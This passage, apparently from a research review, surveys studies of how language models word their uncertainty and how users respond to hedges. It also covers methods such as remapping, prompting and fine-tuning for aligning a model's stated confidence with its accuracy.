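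One reason is that a phrase's MIC depends on how hard the task is. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between MIC and accuracy across datasets was above 0.6. A user who learned what "probably" meant on easy questions would therefore tend to trust it too much on hard ones.

The phrases also fell in a narrow range, like the three hedges in the trivia column. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the MICs on each dataset by their mean and got averages of 0.08 to 0.29. Since a MIC can't exceed 1, the standard deviations were no larger than these ratios. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation was therefore no more than about 0.08, the same as the average distance between a single sentence and its phrase's MIC. The choice of phrase gave little information about how confident the model was in a particular answer.

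Larger models used each hedging phrase more consistently but distinguished less between phrases. This may be partly because they are sure of more of their answers, which would push the internal confidence behind every phrase towards 1. Liu and Cohan reply that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but that range doesn't show how many answers were near 0.

The average rank correlation between the orders of a model's phrases on different datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but for some models it depended heavily on including unhedged sentences. In the invented table, the correlation is 0.8, because only "probably" and "I think" change places. Without the first row, which has no hedge, it falls to 0.5, although the hedges are unchanged. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences from the real data, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for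 Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, the contrast between hedging and not hedging carries over to new tasks much better than the order of the hedges does, so a developer could still use that contrast as a simple warning sign.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared phrases with correctness instead of internal confidence. They fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which of GPT-4o's science answers were right. "I think" received 0.71 (people give it 0.63), "almost certain" 0.68 (people give it 0.92) and "very likely" 0.36 (people give it 0.85). The fitted values run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests the researchers rescaled them. If so, their order is more informative than their size.

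The ordinary meanings of hedging phrases are still somewhat useful for telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. When Duan and colleagues scored answers using the values people assign to these phrases, the AUC was clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school-level maths problems, where the AUC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones.

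### Hedging in five languages

Most of this research is in English, and languages differ in how much people hedge. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 *MMLU* questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Their prompts included example answers that expressed certainty or doubt. Crowdworkers then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

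GPT-4o largely followed the conventions of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% of its phrases in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

Across the five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. In a separate accuracy test on the same kind of question, its error rates were 19% in English and 24% in Mandarin, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more likely to be correct. For the larger Llama model in English, 36% of strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 33% in the accuracy test, so strong wording did not indicate that an answer was more likely to be correct.

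Comparisons between languages are less certain. GPT-4o produced the requested kind of phrase in 89% of its French answers, but only 29% in English and 23% in Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues excluded the other answers, so the results for each language may be based on quite different questions.

They then studied how people respond, using Zhou and colleagues' game, in which players choose whether to rely on an answer or look it up. The players were bilingual in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people in each group. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Players relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. There was no Mandarin group because the models had produced too few weak phrases in that language.

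The Japanese-English bilinguals also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. This may be sensible, because a hedge added out of habit reveals little about the speaker's doubts. But it means that a model's extra hedging in Japanese protects users less than the same hedging would in English.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying how often people rely on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.79 × 0.149, or about 12%, in Japanese and 0.66 × 0.113, or about 7%, in English. The calculation leaves out how often the model uses strong wording. At most 41% of its Japanese phrases were strong, so the risk over all answers could be much closer to the English figure, or even below it. The calculation also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography trivia.

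Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones. Models seldom express certainty or doubt unless a prompt asks for it, so most of their answers already take the form that people rely on most. Adding "I'm certain" to the best answers is therefore unlikely to make them stand out. To help users tell reliable answers from doubtful ones, a model has to hedge the doubtful ones and leave the rest plain.

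## Testing whether hedges close the gap

Hedges can bring user confidence closer to internal confidence only if readers respond to them. Users did respond in Experiment 2, which varied the certainty and length of explanations. Their ratings were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors above 100 for both differences with all three models, which is very strong evidence that the wording affects users' ratings.

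Participants also agreed moderately with each other. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine versions of the explanations, then correlated these averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the short answers.

Even if users respond strongly to wording, it doesn't make them better judges when the wording is unrelated to how likely the answer is to be right, as in Experiment 2. Hedges are informative only if their wording follows the model's internal confidence.

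### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used a rule with two thresholds, where *p* is the model's internal confidence in its answer:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. Three answers show how the rule works:

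| Internal confidence | Position | Opening words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Below 0.65 | "I am not sure" |
| 0.70 | Between 0.65 and 0.75 | "I am somewhat sure" |
| 0.92 | Above 0.75 | "I am sure" |

The thresholds were 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for gpt-4o-mini. An answer with an internal confidence of 0.62 would therefore begin with "I am not sure" from GPT-3.5, "I am somewhat sure" from PaLM 2 and "I am sure" from gpt-4o-mini. This difference makes some sense because gpt-4o-mini's internal confidence was too low and the other two models' was too high.

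The researchers tested this rule on existing ratings from Experiment 2 rather than running a new experiment. They kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the wording that the rule would choose. The table compares these ratings with those for default explanations in Experiment 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ECE, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
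| User ECE, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Internal ECE | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| User AUC, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| User AUC, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Internal AUC | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

The calibration gap fell from 0.16 to about 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.14 to 0.07 for PaLM 2. On the short answers, users were better calibrated than gpt-4o-mini. This is possible because users see only the words, so a low threshold for "I am sure" can compensate for internal confidence that is too low.

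The discrimination gap shrank by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for gpt-4o-mini. The Bayes factor for the improvement in AUC was above 100 for GPT-3.5 and gpt-4o-mini but only 6.5 for PaLM 2. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable with only three phrases, because a reader can't tell an answer with 0.80 confidence from one with 0.99 if both begin with "I am sure".

Experiment 3 repeated the test with 81 new participants and a different way of adding hedges. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to rewrite their own default explanations as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure. This produced more varied wording, such as "I am not entirely sure, but I believe the answer is". With matched wording, user ECE was 0.158 for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 for PaLM 2, and AUC was 0.678 and 0.689.

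ECE fell by a similar amount in Experiment 3, which did not vary length and whose rewritten explanations could keep most of the original text. This result matters because some of the improvement in calibration in the main comparison could have come from length instead of wording. The matched ratings from Experiment 2 included many short explanations and bare statements, and shorter text lowers user confidence.

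### How much the simulation proves

Filtering old ratings is a reasonable way to simulate matched wording, but it leaves only about a third of the data, or about 13 ratings per person. It also can't show how people would react to a system whose hedges are consistently informative. Users who saw many such answers and learned which were right might rely on the hedges more than these participants did.

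More seriously, the researchers chose the thresholds using the same ratings they then used to measure the improvement, which makes the results look better than they would on new data. For each model and experiment, they searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC. Experiment 3 doesn't solve this, because it had its own tuned thresholds.

Steyvers and colleagues reply with a sensitivity analysis. For GPT-3.5 in Experiment 2, they averaged the results over all the threshold pairs they had tried:

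| GPT-3.5 | User ECE | User AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.203 | 0.649 |
| Best thresholds | 0.150 | 0.694 |

A little over half of the improvement remains when it is averaged over the threshold pairs. The average is a hard test because it includes thresholds that nobody would choose, such as pairs so high that nearly every answer begins with "I am not sure". But only 52% of the pairs gave at least moderate evidence of a better AUC, so a developer can't pick thresholds at random. Choosing thresholds on half of the questions and measuring their effect on the other half would have been a cleaner test.

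The paper's AUC formula gives no credit for ties, which makes the size of the gains somewhat less certain. If default explanations led people to repeat the same high rating, hedges would break up those ties and raise AUC even if people's judgement did not improve. For ties to explain the whole gain, the share of tied pairs would have to fall by 21 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 10 for PaLM 2. Ties could therefore most easily explain the gain for PaLM 2 in Experiment 2.

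Matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They were better at recognising doubtful answers, but they usually didn't know the right one and couldn't look it up during the study.

### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on people who could check the answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including their own internet searches. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions.

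In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
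|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two hedged groups was not significant either, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges improve accuracy more than impersonal ones. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

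It may seem puzzling that randomly placed hedges helped at all. A breakdown of participants' accuracy by whether the AI was right offers an explanation:

| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

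In both groups, a hedge on a wrong answer helped people more than a hedge on a right answer harmed them. Checking probably explains much of this difference. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search will usually confirm a right answer and sometimes expose a wrong one, so a hedge that prompts a search can be useful even if it is misplaced.

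First-person hedges also seem to have made people more cautious about answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, 43.6% of people in the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with about 33% in the other two AI groups. People's explanations for the hedges are consistent with this, since 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, where more people blamed hard questions or conflicting sources.

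This general caution seems to account for more of the gain in accuracy than the individual hedges do. Within the first-person group, people answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it did not, not a significant difference. The same caution would help less with an AI that was nearly always right.

Microsoft cites the study in its guidance for designers on ways to reduce over-reliance, but warns that these can backfire and tells teams to test them with their own users.

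Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game *Codenames* to simulate getting help from a language model. Medium uncertainty in the model's wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate. This may not hold for medical questions, which have little in common with a word game, and players can't identify bad hints from a general level of doubt. Still, the result suggests that a designer who tests only "sure" against "not sure" could miss the best wording.

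### Hedges placed perfectly and by the model

A researcher can test how much the placement of hedges matters by keeping their wording constant and changing only which answers include them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) did this with recordings of a puzzle game. In each recording, a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chose one of 24 pieces and placed it. The person could not see the pieces or the board, and the model often just repeated the person's description.

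The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK. For each move, participants rated how likely it was that the model had chosen the intended piece. They also decided whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece in only 36% of the moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
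|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description and perfectly placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description and the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

Participants who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise description helped a lot because participants could compare it with the instruction. An exact description of what a model has done can sometimes help users more than a statement of how sure it is.

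For the perfectly placed hedges, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No real system could do this, but the test shows what the best possible placement could achieve. People in this group told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

To produce the model's own hedges, GPT-4.1 gave a probability for each available piece, and software added a hedge when the probabilities were spread out enough. These hedges therefore came from stated confidence, not token probabilities. The next table compares acceptance of the same moves with the description alone and with each hedged version.

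| Moves | Description alone | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect placement** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% | 74% |
| **The model's own placement** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The fall from 59% to 34% is statistically significant. With the model's own hedges, the fall from 57% to 41% could be chance, and the fall from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 moves, which the researchers did not test separately. People separated right moves from wrong ones significantly better with perfectly placed hedges than with the model's own.

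The comparison put the model's hedges at a disadvantage because they were close to random. They fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, 42 moves chosen at random would have included about 27 wrong ones. The probability GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece had an AUC of 0.50 on the moves in the study, compared with 0.65 in the full set of recordings. The experiment shows the effect of hedges based on a useless signal, but it provides little evidence about hedges based on a good one, such as GPT-3.5's internal confidence in the multiple-choice questions.

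When Poelitz and colleagues added similar pieces to the board, errors became much more common, but the model's probabilities hardly spread out. Its confidence often shifted from the right piece to a single look-alike, so a rule that adds hedges when the probabilities are spread out would miss many of these errors.

Even when hedges were perfectly placed, so that every hedge marked a wrong move, people accepted a third of the hedged moves. They did notice the doubt. They rated how confident the model sounded at 36 out of 100, compared with 87 for the same moves without a hedge. But their rating of how likely the move was to be right fell only from 63 to 46. Participants had no way to learn that a hedge always meant an error, and their choices had no effect on the game.

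### Confidence labels before and after the truth

A product can also show confidence outside the text of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Whether the answer was right did not depend on the confidence shown.

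Some screenshots had no indicator, and some had only links to sources. The rest showed high or low confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence with sources. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. The 0.15-point difference between high and low confidence is small, especially since one of the low-confidence indicators put the model's confidence at 30%.

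After people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of confidence indicator they had seen no longer had a significant effect on their trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect. Among people who had seen an indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by an average of 1.42 for wrong ones.

Confidence indicators could still be useful. Once someone knows that an answer is wrong, its confidence label adds no information about that answer. The label is meant to help people before they find out, and it could also affect how they treat the next answer. The experiment can't test either effect on behaviour, because each person saw only one answer and had no decision to make.

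Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more than hesitant ones. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after errors with a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 points after errors with a low-confidence one. Some of the difference may arise because the high-confidence indicators had probably already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest another reason for the weak effects. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Developers who show a confidence percentage should therefore say what it measures.

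### Why placement matters

These results fit a simple calculation. Let *h*ᵥᵥ be the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and *h*ᵣ the share of right answers that do. Let *d*ᵥᵥ and *d*ᵣ be how far a hedge lowers acceptance of a wrong answer and of a right one. If hedges affect only the answers that carry them, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grows by

$$G=h_w d_w-h_r d_r$$

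If a hedge lowers acceptance by the same amount *d* for right and wrong answers, the acceptance gap between them grows by *d*(*h*ᵥᵥ − *h*ᵣ), where *h*ᵥᵥ and *h*ᵣ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the model hedges. Hedges then help only if the model hedges a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. For example, if a model hedges three of its four wrong answers and two of its six right ones, and each hedge lowers acceptance by 25 points, the gap grows by 25 × (0.75 − 0.33), or about 10 points. If the model hedged half of its wrong answers and half of its right ones, the gap would not change.

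In the puzzle experiment, perfect placement put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and lowered acceptance of the hedged moves by 25 points. That alone would produce an increase of about 12 points. The actual increase was about 16, partly because people also became more cautious about wrong moves without a hedge.

The calculation also suggests that a realistic signal would help only a little. Over the full set of moves, a rule that hedged the more uncertain half of each model's choices would have covered 57% to 68% of the wrong ones and 41% to 48% of the right ones, depending on the model. These hedging rates differ by very roughly 20 points, so a hedge that lowered acceptance by 25 points would widen the gap in acceptance between right and wrong choices by only about 5 points.

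The study by Kim and colleagues shows a second way for hedges to help. The hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, but people could check the answers, so *d*ᵥᵥ was larger than *d*ᵣ. Accuracy was nine points higher with first-person hedges than with none, although Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as finding no gain.

Checking can't always make up for poorly placed hedges, because the result also depends on how often the AI is right. In the per-answer figures, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. Placed at random, such hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These are rough estimates from eight questions, but many current systems are well above both thresholds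 on ordinary requests, so their hedges have to be placed more precisely than those of less accurate models.

### The cost of hedging everything

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found a wrong answer with high confidence much worse than a right answer with low confidence, which gives developers some reason to lean towards caution. But if a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't help users choose which ones to check.

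Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and that users look up every hedged answer and accept the rest.

| Hedges | Answers looked up | Errors caught | Lookups per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| On 7 wrong and 18 right answers | 25 | 7 | 3.6 |
| On none | 0 | 0 | – |

If the model hedges every answer, users can catch all the errors, but they do as much work as they would without the model. This is the right choice in some fields. For example, a pharmacist who has to verify every dose anyway loses nothing if the model hedges each one. For most purposes, the selective rule is better because users catch most of the errors with a quarter of the effort.

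Zhou and colleagues designed a trivia game in which players saw only the opening words of each answer. Players relied on answers beginning "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, but on those beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. People are less likely to reject a hedged answer when they can read all of it, as the medical questions showed.

Milder phrases had smaller effects in the same game. Players relied on answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those introduced with "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time. A developer who needs some caution on most answers could use phrases like these and keep "I'm not sure" for the most doubtful ones.

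Users may also come to ignore a hedge that is always there. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that the major chatbots all carry a warning that they can make mistakes, yet people often accept wrong answers without checking them. A standing notice is easier to ignore than a hedge in the answer itself, but neither helps users judge a particular answer if it never changes.

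Frequent hedges can also make people less willing to use a system at all. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges on half of the answers lowered people's willingness to rely on the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. That may be good if the AI is wrong half the time, but users of a more accurate one could turn to a worse source instead.

A developer who measures only calibration could miss all these drawbacks, because a hedge on every answer can lower users' ECE without raising their AUC.

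## Correcting stated confidence by prompting and training

A developer whose model states the wrong confidence can adjust the number after the model writes it, change the prompt, or train the model further. The first two methods often correct only the average level of confidence. Helping users tell right answers from wrong ones usually takes training, and some of that training lowers the model's accuracy.

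### Remapping the numbers

To remap stated confidence, a developer collects model answers marked right or wrong, finds the accuracy at each stated confidence level and fits a curve to the results. Software then replaces each number the model states with the curve's value for that number. The model doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

For the model that was right 70%, 72% and 73% of the time when it stated 85%, 90% and 95%, the curve replaces each stated confidence with the matching accuracy. On those answers, ECE falls from 0.185 to 0, but AUC stays at 0.51. The Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20, which is what the model would get by stating 72% every time.

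The curve always rises, so it keeps the answers in the same order and AUC can't change. A curve with flat stretches would create ties, which can change AUC slightly, but it can't add information about which answers are wrong.

Fitting a separate curve for each subject does add information. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer and gets 50 of 100 maths questions and 90 of 100 history questions right. Separate curves would lower its confidence to 50% for maths and leave it at 90% for history, which would raise AUC over all 200 answers from 0.50 to 0.74. AUC within each subject would stay at 0.50.

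The developer should test the curve on answers that were not used to fit it. With only 20 answers at one confidence level, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a perfect fit may be mostly noise.

A curve fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured sampling consistency in GPT-4.1-mini. On average it was too high relative to accuracy, with an ECE of 0.29 on the expert questions of *MMLU-Pro* and 0.08 on *TriviaQA*. A curve fitted on the expert questions would probably lower confidence too much on trivia.

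Better calibration doesn't guarantee better faithfulness either. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single fitted number. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, faithfulness rose in eight, fell in five and stayed the same in three.

### Prompting for faithful wording

Liu and colleagues designed *MetaFaith* to make a model's wording match its internal confidence without any training. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a master prompt with which to write instructions for other models. The instructions took one of three approaches:

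- The model reflects on its own thinking before it answers.
- The model plays an agent that is very good at judging its own certainty.
- The model plays the same agent and also sees examples of hedging phrases.

A developer adds one of these instructions to the system prompt, so the method works with any model that follows instructions. The third approach worked best, and the table shows its effect on *PopQA*, a set of factual questions, averaged over 20 versions of the instruction. The score is the balanced faithfulness measure, on which a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5.

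| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Agent description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Most of the gain came from instructions that only gave examples of hedges. The description of a self-aware agent added 0.04 to 0.06. Across all ten datasets, the full method raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over the simple request. None of the 12 other prompting strategies that Liu and colleagues tried, such as worked examples and personas, raised a model's average by more than about 0.08.

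Human judges preferred the *MetaFaith* replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time. The judges were comparing replies, so their preference doesn't show that readers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same as with the simple request. But *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by some of the same researchers, reports that this kind of prompting lowers accuracy. Both could be true if the simple request already lowers accuracy compared with an ordinary prompt. A developer should therefore compare the new prompt's accuracy with that of the prompt already in use.

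### Fine-tuning on measured accuracy

Fine-tuning can teach a model to state useful numerical confidence estimates in a single reply. Lin, Hilton and Evans gave an early demonstration in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on many types of elementary maths problem, with the same target confidence for every problem of a given type. They chose maths partly because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so the model could not succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt.

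The trained model was reasonably well calibrated, including on types of problem it had not seen in training. Neither simple cues, such as the size of the numbers, nor the model's token probabilities explained its calibration.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth set a separate target for each question. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
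2. Find the most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it.
3. Look up how often answers with that level of consistency are right in the same dataset, and add a random amount of up to 5 points in either direction.
4. Train the model to reply with the most common answer and the resulting number.

For example, if eight of ten samples agree on an *MMLU-Pro* question, the consistency is 0.8. If answers with that consistency are right only 35% of the time, the training example includes a stated confidence between 30% and 40%.

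The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before and after training. For the first three tests, the model trained on other questions from the same dataset. For the last three, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law, it trained on the first three datasets combined.

| Test | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMLU-Pro* | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 30% → 33% |
| *GSM8K* | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 21% → 21% |
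| *TriviaQA* | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 49% → 50% |
| *TruthfulQA* | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 81% → 78% |
| *MetaMedQA* | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 69% → 68% |
| *LegalBench* | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 58% → 62% |

Accuracy barely changed on the first three tests, which is expected because the model trained on its own most common answers, right or wrong. The improvement in AUC is therefore unlikely to come from more accurate answers.

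The starting ECEs are higher than they would be on an ordinary set of questions because the researchers removed many questions on which all ten sampled answers agreed, which left harder ones. On the full *GSM8K* set, the model's most common answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 23% on the test questions. Its stated confidence before training averaged about 96%, so its ECE on the full set would have been about 0.50 instead of 0.75, which is still large.

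After training, the model's stated confidence was almost as informative as its consistency across ten samples, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.80 respectively on the *GSM8K* test questions. Sampling is needed only during training, so users get the confidence number with an ordinary reply.

Converting consistency scores into accuracy estimates before training improved only calibration. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw scores instead, AUC was about the same, but ECE on *GSM8K* was 0.37 rather than 0.04. The conversion has the same effect as remapping, except that the curve is built into the training data. A developer who values faithfulness over accuracy might still prefer the raw scores.

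Adding random amounts to the training targets had no clear effect on ECE or AUC, but it made the model less likely to repeat the same few confidence values. On *TriviaQA*, the model stated 81 different values when trained with the random amounts and 12 when trained without them.

### What transfers to new tasks

Training helped less on unfamiliar subjects, and ECE on *TruthfulQA* got worse. One possible reason is that the model learned to state low confidence in general, which would make it underconfident on a test where it gets about 80% right. It may have learned this if the training questions were as hard as the test questions in the first three datasets, where it got only a fifth to a half right.

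Training on a single dataset was riskier. After training only on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on *GSM8K* fell from 21% to 6%, even though its AUC on *GSM8K* rose from 0.53 to 0.63. A developer who checked only confidence would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the skill transfers to another way of expressing confidence, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons did not improve the confidence scores it gave for single questions, and training on single questions did not reliably improve its comparisons.

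Training on both tasks worked better for single questions. On *MetaMedQA*, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC rose to 0.79 and its ECE fell to 0.15. But Llama did worse at comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone. A developer should therefore train and test a model on the form of confidence the product will use.

### A failed attempt on a small model

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a similar, preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were.

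The plan was to keep a question only if the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not train on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with very high targets. After training, AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Under the registered rules, this result required stopping the project.

The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence. In an unplanned follow-up test, training the model on all 2,000 questions raised its AUC to 0.77. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.50, so the improvement did not come from practising the reply format.

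The second version still had serious faults. It stated either 5% or 95% confidence on nearly every question, although it was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. Remapping the two values to 22% and 77% would correct the calibration but would not restore the 7.5 points of accuracy that the model lost on trivia.

The study compares this AUC of 0.77 with 0.999 for the ten samples and concludes that training lost about a quarter of the signal. That comparison is misleading because the ten-sample score counts how many answers were right, which a deployed system could not compute without knowing the correct answers.

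Steyvers and colleagues avoided the filter's problem by keeping questions the model usually gets wrong and limiting the share it answers with perfect consistency. Their models were also stronger, so the data may not explain the whole difference. A developer can at least check the spread of target values before training.

### Why a Brier penalty rewards the true probability

Reinforcement learning needs no target confidence for each question. The model states a number, and the reward depends on that number and on whether the answer was right. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*. The expected Brier penalty is

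$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *c*, and the squared term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so stating the true probability gives the smallest expected penalty. If *p* is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.3625 for stating 95%. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right averages 0.60 in both cases, so it doesn't train the model to state 60% rather than 95%.

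A Brier penalty alone creates a different problem, because a model can avoid it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the penalty from the ordinary reward:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

Here *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table compares the average rewards for three kinds of reply when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

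| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, 95% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

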